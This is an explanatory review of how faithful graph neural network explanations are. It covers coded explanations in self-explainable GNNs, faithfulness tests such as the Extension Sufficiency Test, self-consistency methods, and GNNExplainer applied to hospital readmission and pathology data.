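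The theorem covers five architectures: GSAT, its counterpart LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN. As a safeguard, CAL trains an extra classifier on the nodes left out of the explanation and rewards it for maximally uncertain predictions, which should push useful information into the explanation. But the classifier can produce such predictions by ignoring its input and giving every label the same probability, however much information the leftover nodes contain.

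### Red, blue, green and violet

Azzolin and colleagues illustrate the theorem with graphs of red and blue nodes, where the task is to decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, neither of which has any edges. These two form an anchor set. The extractor compares the numbers of red and blue nodes, then outputs violet if there are more blue nodes and green otherwise. With some invented counts, this gives:

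| Red | Blue | Explanation | Prediction | Explanation after swap | Prediction after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | Green | Not more blue | Violet | Not more blue |
| 7 | 15 | Violet | More blue | Green | More blue |
| 10 | 10 | Green | Not more blue | Violet | Not more blue |

Every prediction is correct, and no explanation contains a red or blue node. If four of the first graph's red nodes were recoloured blue, giving 8 red and 13 blue, the explanation would change from green to violet and the prediction would flip, although the green and violet nodes would be unchanged. The training objective doesn't discourage such explanations. In GSAT, an explanation containing all 21 red and blue nodes of the first graph would incur 21 times the penalty of the green node.

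In the last two columns, the extractor and the classifier both swap the meanings of green and violet. The extractor outputs violet where it used to output green, and the classifier converts violet into "not more blue". The two changes cancel out, so accuracy and the penalty stay the same. Two equally good models can therefore give opposite explanations for every graph. With ten labels and ten anchor nodes, there would be 10!, or about 3.6 million, equally good codes.

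Explanations can be inconsistent in other ways. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, find that explanations differ between training runs because the pressure to be concise is too weak, so they contain more than they need. In the coloured graphs, explanations are inconsistent even though each is as concise as it can be.

### What this could look like in a multimodal graph

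The following example is only an illustration, since Azzolin and colleagues didn't study multimodal models. Suppose every photograph in a collection has a scene graph that includes "sky" and "ground", and the question is always "Is the person holding the frisbee?" An extractor could look for the "holding" edge in the full scene graph, then output "sky" for yes and "ground" for no. A user who saw a correct answer with the sky highlighted might conclude that the model relied on something in the background, such as the weather, when it used the right relation and the explanation left that relation out. A faithful explanation would contain two nodes, the person and the frisbee, so a penalty on the number of nodes would favour "sky" alone.

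Few real collections have an object that appears in every image, but Azzolin and colleagues also proved a more general version that doesn't require one. The code can use different subgraphs in different graphs, as long as each subgraph stands for only one label and every graph contains at least one subgraph that stands for that graph's label. For example, "sky" and "wall" could both mean yes, and "ground" and "floor" could both mean no, which would cover both outdoor and indoor photographs. If these subgraphs are no larger than the true explanation, the code scores at least as well as that explanation on the training objective.

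Graphs with whole modalities as nodes would be especially easy to use this way, because every input has a language node, a vision node and a sound node. A classifier could ignore what the nodes contain and respond only to which node it received. A sentiment model might then select the language node for every positive clip and the sound node for every negative one. For the negative clips, the display would appear to show that the model relied on the speaker's voice, even though the model used the sound node only as a code for "negative".

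### Limits of the theorem

Theorem 1 shows that such solutions exist and that no solution does better on the training objective. It doesn't show that training finds them, and in practice only some trained models give uninformative explanations. The objective also doesn't always favour the code. If one informative node is enough to determine the label, showing that node incurs the same penalty as showing an anchor node.

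The construction also requires an extractor that can solve the whole task. If the extractor is too weak to count red and blue nodes, it can't encode the result. The assumption that each graph has one correct label suits questions about whether an object is present better than it suits emotion recognition, because people often disagree about what a speaker feels. The assumption of a hard extractor is closer to practice, since many of these models include a mechanism that pushes scores towards their extremes.

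Some self-explainable GNNs fall outside the theorem. DIR and SUNNY, for example, always keep a fixed fraction of the nodes, so they have no size penalty that a one-node code could reduce. Designs that compare the input with learned prototypes or use decision trees also fall outside it. The theorem doesn't directly cover the question-specific graphs and fusion graphs described earlier either, because those models don't extract a subgraph and predict from it alone. In a talk about the paper in May 2026, Azzolin and colleagues said that their insights carry over to graph transformers, but they haven't proved this.

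One possible defence, taken from models that classify text, adds a second predictor that predicts the label from whatever the explanation leaves out, and trains the extractor to make that predictor fail. In the coloured graphs, the second predictor would receive all the red and blue nodes and succeed easily, so the extractor would have to move them into the explanation. Azzolin and colleagues doubt that this is enough to rule out coded explanations. They also point out that it pushes the extractor to include redundant or misleadingly correlated parts of the graph, which makes explanations longer.

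### Scores that don't behave like probabilities

An earlier theoretical result concerns models whose scores lie between 0 and 1. In many of them, a score is officially the probability that an edge belongs to the explanation. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, asked whether the classifier treats the scores that way. If it did, the model's prediction would be the average of the classifier's predictions over all possible subgraphs, weighted by their probabilities:

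$$\mathbb{E}[g(R)]=\sum_{R\subseteq G}g(R)\prod_{k\in R}\alpha_k\prod_{k\notin R}(1-\alpha_k)$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the score of edge $k$. A graph with 30 edges has more than a billion subgraphs, so computing this average exactly is impractical. Most models instead run the classifier once on a "soft" graph that keeps every edge and multiplies the message along each edge by that edge's score.

The two calculations can give different results. In a graph of two nodes joined by an edge with a score of 0.5, a two-layer network that only adds up messages sends part of the first node's information to the second node and back. If the edge is either present or absent, this information returns at full strength half the time and not at all the other half, for an average of 0.5. In the soft graph, the score halves the message in each direction, which leaves 0.25. Chen and colleagues proved that this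 mismatch is unavoidable in linear GNNs with more than one layer, and argue that it can be worse in ordinary nonlinear ones. In their illustration, the average over subgraphs identifies a house-shaped motif, while the soft graph leads to the wrong answer, "cycle". They argue that the mismatch also distorts the training of the extractor, which then selects worse subgraphs.

To measure the consequences, they define counterfactual fidelity, which requires that whenever the true label probabilities of two graphs differ by a meaningful amount, the model's predictions differ by at least some fraction of that amount. They prove that a model has this property if it closely approximates the true probabilities. For example, if the true probabilities differ by 0.5 and each prediction is within 0.1 of the truth, the predictions must differ by at least 0.3.

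This guarantee doesn't exclude coded explanations. The model that outputs green and violet nodes predicts every label perfectly, so it has perfect counterfactual fidelity under this definition. Fidelity here is defined by comparing predictions with true labels, regardless of whether the highlighted nodes are relevant.

Chen and colleagues propose two remedies. GMT-lin applies the edge scores in only one round of message passing, so the information in the two-node example would return at the correct strength of 0.5. However, the other rounds use the original graph, so edges outside the explanation still carry messages. GMT-sam samples several subgraphs and averages the classifier's predictions for them. Its guarantee is fairly weak at practical sample sizes. With two labels and 100 samples, the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.2 with a probability of at least 63%.

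The experimental results are more encouraging. Chen and colleagues estimated counterfactual fidelity by randomly changing the edge scores and measuring how much the predictions changed. On a synthetic dataset and a dataset of molecules, GSAT's predictions changed a third to a half as much as those of the sampling method, GMT-sam. They also tested the methods on synthetic graphs in which a planted motif determines the label, measuring how well each method ranked the motif's edges above the others. On this measure, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. In one version of the test, GMT-sam scored 85.5 and GSAT 74.5. GMT-sam's accuracy was initially 46.9%, slightly below GSAT's 47.5%, but rose to 60.1% after the researchers froze the extractor and trained a new classifier on its output.

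A new classifier could also learn to decode a coded explanation, so the gain in accuracy doesn't rule out coded explanations. The better ranking of motif edges is stronger evidence against them, because a code made of irrelevant nodes would have scored badly. All of these tests used graphs with a single kind of input, such as molecules, sentences or digit images divided into patches.

### What the smallest explanation leaves out

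Coded explanations work because the classifier can attach any meaning to a node. In 2025, Azzolin and colleagues removed that freedom by assuming a classifier that gives the correct label for any graph it receives, including a fragment. Such a classifier can't use the colour code. A fragment with only a violet node has no blue nodes, so its correct label is "not more blue", and it can't stand for the opposite.

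They proved that models such as GSAT are then optimal exactly when they output minimal explanations. A minimal explanation is the smallest subgraph that, on its own, gets the same label from the classifier as the whole graph. This result also assumes perfect accuracy and a hard extractor.

Minimal explanations can still be uninformative. Suppose a photograph shows three cyclists in helmets beside a tree, and the question is "Is every cyclist wearing a helmet?" The tree alone is a minimal explanation for "yes", because a scene without cyclists contains no cyclist without a helmet. Azzolin and colleagues proved a general version of this result using two classifiers. One accepts any graph that has at least one edge, and the other accepts only graphs in which every node has an edge. The minimal explanations are single edges for any graph that both accept, and single nodes for any graph that both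 reject. Even all the explanations for every graph on which the two models agree would therefore not be enough to tell them apart.

A prime implicant is a stricter kind of explanation. It must keep the same label whichever parts of the original graph are added back, and it must contain no unnecessary parts. The tree is not a prime implicant, because adding back a cyclist without the edge to the helmet changes the label. A prime implicant would have to include all three cyclists and their helmets.

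For positive answers to questions about whether something exists, minimal explanations are also prime implicants. One dog is enough to answer "yes" to "Is there a dog?", and adding other objects can't change that answer. Self-explainable GNNs therefore have a sound theoretical basis for tasks such as detecting a particular group of atoms in a molecule or relation in a scene graph, provided the classifier handles fragments correctly. The result doesn't extend to questions that use "every" or "more than". It doesn't help with negative answers either, since any object that isn't a dog is a minimal explanation for "no".

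Stricter explanations can be large and hard to compute. A prime implicant for the question about helmets grows with the number of cyclists, and finding or checking one can require running the model on every possible subgraph. Explanations with high faithfulness scores can also be large. For the classifier that accepts any graph with an edge, the whole graph scores best.

### Adding a rule to the subgraph

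Azzolin and colleagues concluded that some predictions need a different kind of explanation. Their dual-channel GNN combines a self-explainable GNN with a linear model that adds up the features of all the nodes and ignores the edges. A small network learns how much to use each channel. In the task of comparing red and blue nodes, the linear channel can learn a positive weight for blue and a negative weight for red, so the rule can be read directly from the weights.

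They tested whether the models chose the right channel by removing each one in turn:

| Task | Full model | Without subgraph channel | Without linear channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which colour is more common? | 100% | 99–100% | 50% |
| Are there two red nodes and a cycle? | 100% | 50% | 50–60% |
| Which motif does the graph contain? | 93% | 34% | 93% |

The accuracies of these two versions of the model match how the researchers built the tasks. The first task needs only node features, the second needs both node features and graph structure, and the third needs only graph structure. Here the choice of channel is a faithful account of what the model used, because removing a channel had the effect we would expect if that account were true.

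On real data, the models sometimes made little use of the graph. When classifying the sentiment of sentences represented as graphs of words, two of the three versions used only the linear channel, so a drawing of the edges between words would have been irrelevant to their predictions. Their accuracy was 87%, compared with 86% for the same models without that channel.

The linear channel is readable only if the features have names. A weight on "blue" is easy to understand, but the sentiment dataset represents words as vectors from a language model, whose entries have no names, and the features of image regions usually have none either. The training objective also doesn't force a model to use the simpler channel. On a dataset of molecules where a rule about node features was sufficient, one version used the linear channel in nine of ten training runs and the subgraph channel in the tenth.

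## Experiments on models that produce their own explanations

The theorem about coded explanations doesn't establish how often trained models use such codes, or whether the usual measures of faithfulness would detect them. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) had already found limitations in several self-explainable models and in the measures researchers use to judge them.

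Azzolin and colleagues investigated both questions in the paper that contains the theorem. They tested GSAT, SMGNN (which also penalises large explanations) and DIR (which keeps a fixed fraction of the nodes) on four datasets:

- 5,000 graphs like those in the coloured-node example, where only the numbers of red and blue nodes matter.
- Handwritten digits. Each node is a superpixel, which is a patch of similar pixels, and edges join patches that touch.
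- 4,337 molecules, some of which cause genetic mutations. Nodes are atoms and edges are chemical bonds.
- Sentences with a positive or negative sentiment, with words as nodes. Every sentence also has exactly one comma and one full stop, which have no edges.

### Explanations known to be wrong

Azzolin and colleagues made all three models display irrelevant nodes, such as punctuation or background pixels, while reducing accuracy by at most two percentage points.

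They then used these models to test faithfulness measures. Every sentence has one comma and one full stop, so nobody could work out the sentiment from those two nodes. A model that highlights only punctuation but gets more than 80% of sentences right must be using the words, so any good measure should reject its explanations. Earlier researchers had mostly compared their measures with human annotations, or checked that the scores got worse as they gradually randomised an explanation. Neither check shows whether a measure can detect an explanation that is definitely wrong.

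To compare measures, the researchers calculated a rejection ratio, which is the share of explanations that a measure marks as unfaithful:

$$\mathrm{RejRatio}_{\mathcal I}(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(G,R)\in D}\ \max_{G'\in\mathcal I}\ \mathbf 1\{g(e(G))\neq g(e(G'))\}$$

Here $D$ is a set of graphs $G$ with their explanations $R$, and $\mathcal I$ contains the changed graphs $G'$ that the measure allows. The last term is 1 if the model's prediction for $G'$ differs from its prediction for $G$, and 0 otherwise. Because the formula takes the maximum, one change that alters the prediction is enough to reject an explanation. Azzolin and colleagues tried up to 50 changes per graph, and also counted a change if it left the model very unsure of its answer. This formula is for measures of sufficiency; for measures of necessity, the condition is reversed, so an explanation fails if the prediction stays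 the same.

On the coloured nodes, some measures rejected almost none of the bad explanations. One measure deletes edges outside the explanation at random, but the correct answer depends only on the numbers of red and blue nodes, which deleting edges doesn't change. Another replaces everything outside the explanation with the corresponding part of a different graph that has the same label. If blue nodes outnumbered red ones before the swap, they still do afterwards.

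Deleting everything outside the explanation works better, but only for one of the two colours. When only a violet node is left, the model predicts "not more blue", which differs from its original prediction, so the explanation fails. When only a green node is left, the model also predicts "not more blue", but here that matches its original prediction, so the explanation passes.

Measures of necessity don't help here, because the classifier converts green and violet nodes into labels and does no better than chance without them. A code can therefore get a high necessity score even though the highlighted node played no part in working out the answer.

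### The Extension Sufficiency Test

All the sufficiency measures above allow only one kind of change. Azzolin and colleagues proposed the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which allows any graph between the explanation and the full input:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\,g(e(G'))\big)$$

The function $d$ measures the difference between two predictions, so a faithful explanation should score close to 0. EST always keeps the explanation but can remove any combination of other nodes and edges. It takes the largest difference instead of the average, so one large difference isn't averaged away by many small ones. If EST could try every possible $G'$, it would accept all prime implicants and reject any minimal explanation that isn't one, such as the tree given as the explanation for every cyclist wearing a helmet.

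In practice, EST tries a random sample. Wherever another measure rejected almost none of the bad explanations, EST rejected about half or more. For GSAT on the coloured nodes, EST's rejection ratio rose to about 65% with more samples, while the other measures either didn't improve or levelled off at about 17%.

EST misses so many partly because of how it samples. It keeps each node outside the explanation with a probability of one half, then does the same for the remaining edges. Suppose a graph has 7 red and 15 blue nodes and the explanation is the violet node. About 6.7% of samples will have at least as many red nodes as blue ones, which would flip the prediction of a model that counts correctly. With 50 samples, EST would catch the explanation about 97% of the time. With 20 red and 80 blue nodes, the chance is less than one in a billion per sample, so EST would almost certainly miss it.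 Testing the violet node alone would catch both cases, but random samples of a large graph are almost never that small. It would therefore make sense for EST to always test the explanation on its own as well.

EST can also reject a faithful explanation. Removing half the atoms from a molecule can leave fragments unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may change the model's prediction, even if none of the missing atoms mattered. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider rejecting a faithful explanation less harmful than accepting a misleading one.

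The researchers checked for false alarms with models whose explanations contained everything relevant, such as the whole digit and the patches around it. EST rejected 1% to 7% of these explanations. The measure that swaps in part of another graph rejected 35% to 93%, so its rejections are weak evidence that an explanation is bad. The check covered only the coloured nodes and the digits, where the researchers knew what was relevant. EST's false-alarm rate could be higher for molecules or sentences.

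Another experiment shows why plausible explanations need testing. The researchers coloured two corner patches of each digit image so that the colours revealed the label, and produced two models, SMGNN and GSAT, whose explanations highlighted only the digit. When they swapped the colours for those of other digits, SMGNN's accuracy fell from 100% to 0.1% and GSAT's from 99.9% to 3.4%. Blacking out the digit reduced accuracy to about 9%, roughly chance. Both models therefore relied on the digit and on colours that their explanations left out. A test that deletes edges rejected none of SMGNN's explanations, while EST rejected about half of each model's.

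### Results of ordinary training

Azzolin and colleagues also trained the models without steering them towards any particular explanation, but chose settings that favour small ones. DIR, for example, kept 1% of the coloured nodes instead of 50%, and 10% of the words in a sentence instead of 60%. GSAT's settings were the same as before.

| Data | Model | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Rejected by deleting everything else | What the explanations typically show |
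|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | GSAT | 100.0% | 59.3% | 12.0% | One red or one blue node |
| Coloured nodes | DIR | 98.0% | 70.2% | 27.7% | Violet or one blue node |
| Coloured nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | 54.1% | Green and violet, or nothing |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | 1.3% | The digit and some background |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | 68.9% | Background |
| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% | 50.7% | Single atoms |
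| Molecules | SMGNN | 77.9% | 75.2% | 61.9% | Single atoms |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | The whole sentence |
| Sentences | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | 37.8% | Punctuation and common words |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | 1.7% | Emotional words |

The last column describes examples that the researchers inspected, in some cases from a single training run. DIR is missing for digits and molecules because it didn't learn those tasks with such small explanations.

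Some models developed codes, in which an explanation stands for a label, without being encouraged to. In one run, SMGNN highlighted the green and violet nodes when the answer was "not more blue" and nothing when it was "more blue". The theorem assumes that explanations can't be empty. Without that assumption, an empty explanation can also stand for a label, and it incurs no size penalty. EST rejected 99% of the non-empty explanations in this run, but the measure that deletes everything outside the explanation rejected none of them.

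GSAT's explanations for the coloured nodes are wrong in a less obvious way. When blue nodes are in the majority, GSAT highlights a single blue node, even though the model had to compare all the red and blue nodes to get the answer. Deleting everything else doesn't reveal the problem, because one blue node still outnumbers zero red ones and the prediction stays the same. EST reveals it by putting some of the red nodes back.

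The choice of model doesn't predict whether the explanations will be good. SMGNN picks out emotional words in sentences but background patches in images of digits. GSAT finds the digits, but EST rejects most of its explanations for molecules. High accuracy doesn't predict this either, since all three models solve the coloured-node task almost perfectly. Even if a self-explainable GNN gave good explanations on one dataset, users should therefore test it on their own data, and again after retraining. For SMGNN on the coloured nodes, the standard deviation between training runs was 20 percentage points for EST and 45 for the measure that deletes everything outside the explanation.

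A low rejection ratio is only informative if the explanation leaves something out. GSAT scored 0% on the sentences because it returned the whole graph, so EST had nothing to remove. GSAT's 2.4% on the digits is more meaningful, because those explanations omit part of the image. The most useful result is probably SMGNN's 4.3% on the sentences, where the explanations were selective and still contained almost everything that affected the prediction. These figures also depend on the score above which a node counted as highlighted, which was 0.5 for SMGNN and generally 0.9 for GSAT.

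Models that explain themselves with prototypes, typical patterns learned for each class, have also had problems. In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) masked the prototypes that mattered most according to two such models, ProtGNN and PGIB. Masking them should have changed the predictions substantially if the prototypes characterised a class. Liu and colleagues concluded that neither model gives faithful explanations of whole classes. They developed the test alongside a competing model of their own, which did better on it.

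### Explanations that contain too much

A strong penalty on explanation size encourages models to use codes. A weak penalty produces redundant explanations, which vary from one training run to the next. To study this variation, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained four types of model, GSAT, SMGNN, CAL and GAT, ten times each on a synthetic dataset and three datasets of molecules, changing only the random seed. GAT, a graph attention network, has no size penalty.

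The penalty is often too weak because researchers usually choose its strength based on accuracy on held-out data. Keeping an unnecessary edge may not lower accuracy, so this method does little to favor a penalty strong enough to remove it. Graphs in the same dataset also differ, so it is hard to find one penalty that suits them all.

Explanations that include more of the graph than necessary tend to score better on measures of sufficiency. On the Mutagenicity dataset of molecules, GAT's average edge score was 0.89 out of 1, so its explanations included most of each graph. When the model received only the explanation, its predicted label changed for 0.37% of molecules. SMGNN's average edge score was 0.21, but its predicted label changed for 1.72% of molecules. GAT would look more faithful by this measure alone, although its explanations narrow down the possible reasons for a prediction far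 less.

As a remedy, Tai and colleagues trained several models and combined their explanations, which gives less weight to edges that are important to only some of the models. This made explanations more consistent and more accurate, but using five models takes about five times as much computation. The combined explanation could also mislead a user who relies on only one of the models, because an edge that the other four don't use may still have determined that model's prediction.

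### Running the explanation through the model again

Redundant edges can also be found with a single model. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, fed each explanation back into the model that produced it. If the explanation contains everything the model needs, they argue, the model should select the same explanation again:

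$$e(G)=e(e(G))$$

The scores that the models gave to edges often changed. On datasets with annotated explanations, the scores of important edges stayed fairly stable, and most of the changes affected edges that the annotators had marked as unimportant.

Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*. The extractor scores an edge using the vectors of the two nodes it joins, and those vectors depend on messages from neighbouring nodes. In the second pass, the explanation has already weakened some of the edges that carry these messages, so the vectors change and the scores can change too.

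The researchers hypothesise that some edges are more stable than others because the model learns to recognise them as important or unimportant from features of their nodes that don't depend on the surroundings. Under this hypothesis, the scores of all other edges depend mainly on what is around them. To test this, the researchers used SMGNN on a synthetic dataset and measured whether an edge's score changed more when its neighbours' scores did. With a weak size penalty, this pattern appeared mostly in unimportant edges. As the penalty increased, it increasingly appeared in important edges too. Accuracy was 95–97% at weaker penalties but fell to 93% and then 81% at the two strongest. The results fit the hypothesis, but the researchers say they aren't a rigorous causal proof.

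They also proposed a cheap correction called Self-Denoising, which lowers the score of any edge that is unstable:

$$\tilde m_{ij}=\max\big(0,\ (1-\eta\,|m^{(1)}_{ij}-m^{(2)}_{ij}|)\,m^{(1)}_{ij}\big)$$

$m^{(1)}_{ij}$ and $m^{(2)}_{ij}$ are the edge's scores in the first and second pass, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta=1$, an edge that scores 0.9 and then 0.4 ends up with 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. An edge that scores 0.8 and then 0.75 ends up with 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, so the more stable edge now ranks higher.

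The researchers measured how well the scores ranked annotated edges above the others (50 is chance). In the main experiment, the correction improved this ranking for all 16 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain was from 83.5 to 87.4, for GAT on Benzene, a dataset of molecules, but many results were already above 98 and could barely improve. The method adds only 4–6% to the computing time. Combining it with the ensemble generally worked better than the ensemble alone.

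The effect on faithfulness was mixed. With a different type of GNN layer, CAL's prediction changed for 14.8% of Benzene molecules with the correction, compared with 6.2% without it. Tai and colleagues attribute this to the model receiving unfamiliar edge weights, and retraining the classifier reduced the figure to 10.3%. Agreement with annotations measures plausibility, and the digits with coloured corners show that a model can highlight the right parts of the input while also relying on something else.

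A more expensive option is to train the model to be self-consistent. Tai and colleagues did this by freezing part of a trained model and fine-tuning the rest with a penalty for any difference between the two explanations. The results for Mutagenicity show how this can go wrong:

| Model | Ranking of annotated edges | Predictions changed when only the explanation is used | Average edge score |
|---|---|---|---|
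| GAT | 91.7 | 0.37% | 0.89 |
| GAT with Self-Denoising | 93.1 | 1.22% | 0.74 |
| GAT trained for self-consistency | 81.8 | 0.00% | 1.00 |
| SMGNN | 98.1 | 1.72% | 0.21 |
| SMGNN trained for self-consistency | 98.3 | 0.61% | 0.10 |

When GAT was trained for self-consistency, it gave almost every edge the maximum score. Returning the whole graph is perfectly self-consistent and guarantees that the prediction won't change, so the explanations were nearly perfect by both standards but didn't show the user which edges mattered. SMGNN avoids this because its training objective adds a size penalty to GAT's. That penalty accounts for most of the difference in ranking between GAT and the self-consistent SMGNN, with an improvement from 91.7 to 98.1 on its own.

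Self-consistency doesn't rule out codes either. An extractor that returns violet for "more blue" could also learn to return the input node whenever the input is a single node. The second explanation would then always match the first, and the prediction would stay the same, even though violet is irrelevant to the task. EST could expose this code because it also tests graphs that contain the violet node and some of the red and blue ones.

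### What changes with several modalities

All of these experiments used graphs with only one kind of input, such as atoms, words or patches of an image. They show that these failures happen, but the rates in the tables can't be applied to multimodal models. Some features of multimodal graphs probably make uninformative explanations more likely, and others less.

A node for the question appears in every input, so an extractor could use it to encode the answer, just as it could use modality nodes. Powerful encoders also increase this risk, because an extractor must compute an answer before it can encode it. Multimodal models often use large pretrained networks that do much of this computation before the graph is involved.

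Pretrained vectors cause another difficulty. A language model's vector for a comma depends on the words around it, so it can contain information about their sentiment. To avoid this in the sentence experiment, Azzolin and colleagues gave the comma and the full stop each a vector that was the same in every sentence. Multimodal models normally keep the original vectors. If such a model highlights a comma, the classifier may really have used the comma's vector, but the user still won't know which words produced the sentiment. Image regions have the same problem when their vectors include information from outside the region.

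Codes are harder to form when there are many possible answers. A yes-or-no question needs only two signals, and sentiment or diagnosis may need only a few. The model of Norcliffe-Brown and colleagues has 3,000 possible answers and 36 regions. If a similar model had to explain itself by selecting regions, it could send at most 36 different signals with one region and 630 with two, so it would need three regions to cover every answer. But the question narrows the options, and a dozen signals may be enough for a question about colour.

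Tests such as EST need an extra check when part of the input is outside the graph. Suppose a model receives the question separately and answers "a frisbee" from the question alone. No change to the image graph will alter that answer, so EST will accept any explanation, including a patch of grass. Researchers could detect this by also calculating the rejection ratio for randomly chosen regions. If EST accepts those just as often, the test gives no information about the regions that the model highlighted.

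## Explainers applied after training and attention weights

Most multimodal graph models don't select their own explanations, so researchers look for the important parts of the graph after training. They either run a post-hoc explainer on the trained model or read the attention weights it already computes. Both approaches produce attributions, which score how much each edge, node or feature contributed to a prediction.

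### How GNNExplainer works

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, introduced what became one of the most popular post-hoc explainers. GNNExplainer leaves the trained model unchanged and searches for a small part of the graph that is enough to preserve one prediction. Instead of trying every subgraph, it keeps every edge but multiplies its messages by a number between 0 and 1, as in the soft graphs described earlier. These numbers form a soft mask. A second mask does the same for the features of the nodes. Leaving out some smaller terms, GNNExplainer adjusts both masks to minimise

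$$-\log P\big(\hat y \mid A\odot\sigma(M),\ Z+(X-Z)\odot F\big)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\sigma(M_{ij})$$

Here $\hat y$ is the model's original prediction, $A$ is the adjacency matrix and $X$ contains the node features. The function $\sigma$ keeps each entry of the edge mask $M$ between 0 and 1, $F$ is the feature mask, and $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The first part of the formula is small when the model still makes its original prediction, and the second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every edge kept. A masked feature takes a random value $Z$ from the data instead of zero. Otherwise a feature whose true value is close to zero, such as a blood test coded 0 for "normal", would look unimportant, because replacing it with zero would barely change the input.

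Suppose a scene graph has four edges and the model answers "frisbee" with a probability of 0.90. With invented probabilities and $\lambda=0.1$, the costs are:

| Edges kept | Probability of "frisbee" | Prediction cost | Size cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Person–frisbee | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Dog–person | 0.35 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| None | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

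GNNExplainer would highlight the edge between the person and the frisbee. With a penalty of 0.01 per edge it would keep the whole graph, and with a penalty of 2 it would keep nothing, so the explanation depends partly on the penalty the researcher chooses. Researchers also choose how many edges to display. Ying and colleagues set this number to the size of the known answer for artificial data and capped it at ten for real data. If the model could answer "frisbee" from the question alone, the mask with the lowest loss would be empty, but displaying the highest-scoring edges would still show a graph.

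GNNExplainer's objective rewards a subgraph for being sufficient for the prediction, not for being necessary, so in the earlier photograph of three dogs it could highlight any one of them. Its masks also share a weakness with other soft graphs, because a model may treat an edge at half strength differently from an edge that is present half the time. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical assumption behind substituting one for the other fails for neural networks, but say the method usually finds good explanations anyway.

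They tested GNNExplainer on artificial graphs in which a small planted pattern, such as five nodes arranged like a house, determines the labels. It identified the edges of these patterns 17.1% more accurately on average than gradients or averaged attention weights did. Its results in later comparisons are weaker. *NICE* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared explainers, including its own competing method, on eight datasets with known answers. It used F1, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding the right edges and penalizes adding wrong ones. GNNExplainer beat random scoring on seven datasets, for example by 42 to 29 on Indole, but lost to it on Benzene, by 26 to 31.

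### Explaining predictions of hospital readmission

*Multimodal spatiotemporal graph neural networks for improved prediction* (Tang, Tariq and colleagues, 2022) applies GNNExplainer to a multimodal model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Each node is one hospital stay, and edges join stays that are similar in some respect, such as the procedures performed. One GNN processes the chest X-rays from each stay, another processes the health records, which include laboratory results, medications and codes for other illnesses, and a third network combines their outputs. The model scored 0.79 on each of two hospital datasets, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 255 stays that also had a risk score from LACE+, a tool hospitals already use, the model scored 0.77 and LACE+ scored 0.61.

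Tang and colleagues gave GNNExplainer a feature mask for each modality but only one edge mask, because both GNNs use the same edges. For each patient, the explainer ranks imaging features, record features and neighbouring stays. They show four cases, including one false alarm and one missed readmission, and conclude that the most important features reflect the patients' main diagnoses, although the model never received those diagnoses directly.

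A simpler explanation is possible. The model did receive codes for other illnesses, medications and laboratory results, which are related to the diagnoses. Even features picked at random from a heart patient's record would often point to heart disease. The graph also joins stays with similar procedures, so it isn't surprising that patients match their most important neighbours. Heart disease was involved in 44% of all stays and vascular disease in 42%, so two patients will often share one of these by chance.

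The imaging features are even less informative. In each of the four cases, 88 to 93 of the 100 most important features came from the X-rays. These features are outputs of an image network and have no names, so the display averages them into a single row. The conclusion about diagnoses is therefore based on the remaining 7 to 12 features per patient.

Tang and colleagues call this analysis qualitative, and they didn't test whether the explanations were faithful. They could have scrambled the highlighted features, or removed the edge to the most important neighbour, and checked whether this affected predictions more than doing the same to random features or edges. They trained separate models on X-rays and on health records, and found that most of the performance came from the records. This comparison measures how useful each modality is, but not what the combined model used for a particular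 patient. They also found that graphs built from different parts of the record gave similar performance, so the "most important" neighbour could be a different patient in another model that predicts about as well.

### Scoring explainers against pathologists' knowledge

A more systematic way to use medical knowledge comes from pathology, the study of tissue samples. In *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology*, Jaume, Pati and colleagues (2020) trained a GNN to classify breast tissue as benign, atypical (abnormal but not cancerous) or malignant. The nodes are cell nuclei, and edges join nearby nuclei. The graphs contain only image data, but the paper's method for scoring explainers would work for any graph whose nodes have measurable properties.

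The dataset had 4,391 image regions with an average of 1,468 nuclei each. Four explainers ranked the nuclei by importance: GNNExplainer, two gradient-based methods (GraphGrad-CAM and GraphGrad-CAM++), and GraphLRP, which traces the output back through the network. For the 5 to 50 highest-ranked nuclei in each region, the researchers measured properties that pathologists use, such as size, shape and colour texture. They then calculated how much these properties differed between classes, for instance how much larger or smaller the highlighted nuclei tended to be in malignant tissue than in benign tissue.

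Three pathologists separately ranked how relevant each property is for telling each pair of classes apart. The last column below compares their rankings with the measured differences, on a scale from −3 to 3. All figures are sums over the three pairs of classes.

| Explainer | Largest difference for any property | Average difference | Agreement with pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 12.98 | 6.25 | 0.72 |
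| GraphGrad-CAM++ | 9.09 | 5.85 | 1.16 |
| GraphGrad-CAM | 9.01 | 5.80 | 1.14 |
| GraphLRP | 6.07 | 4.44 | −0.87 |
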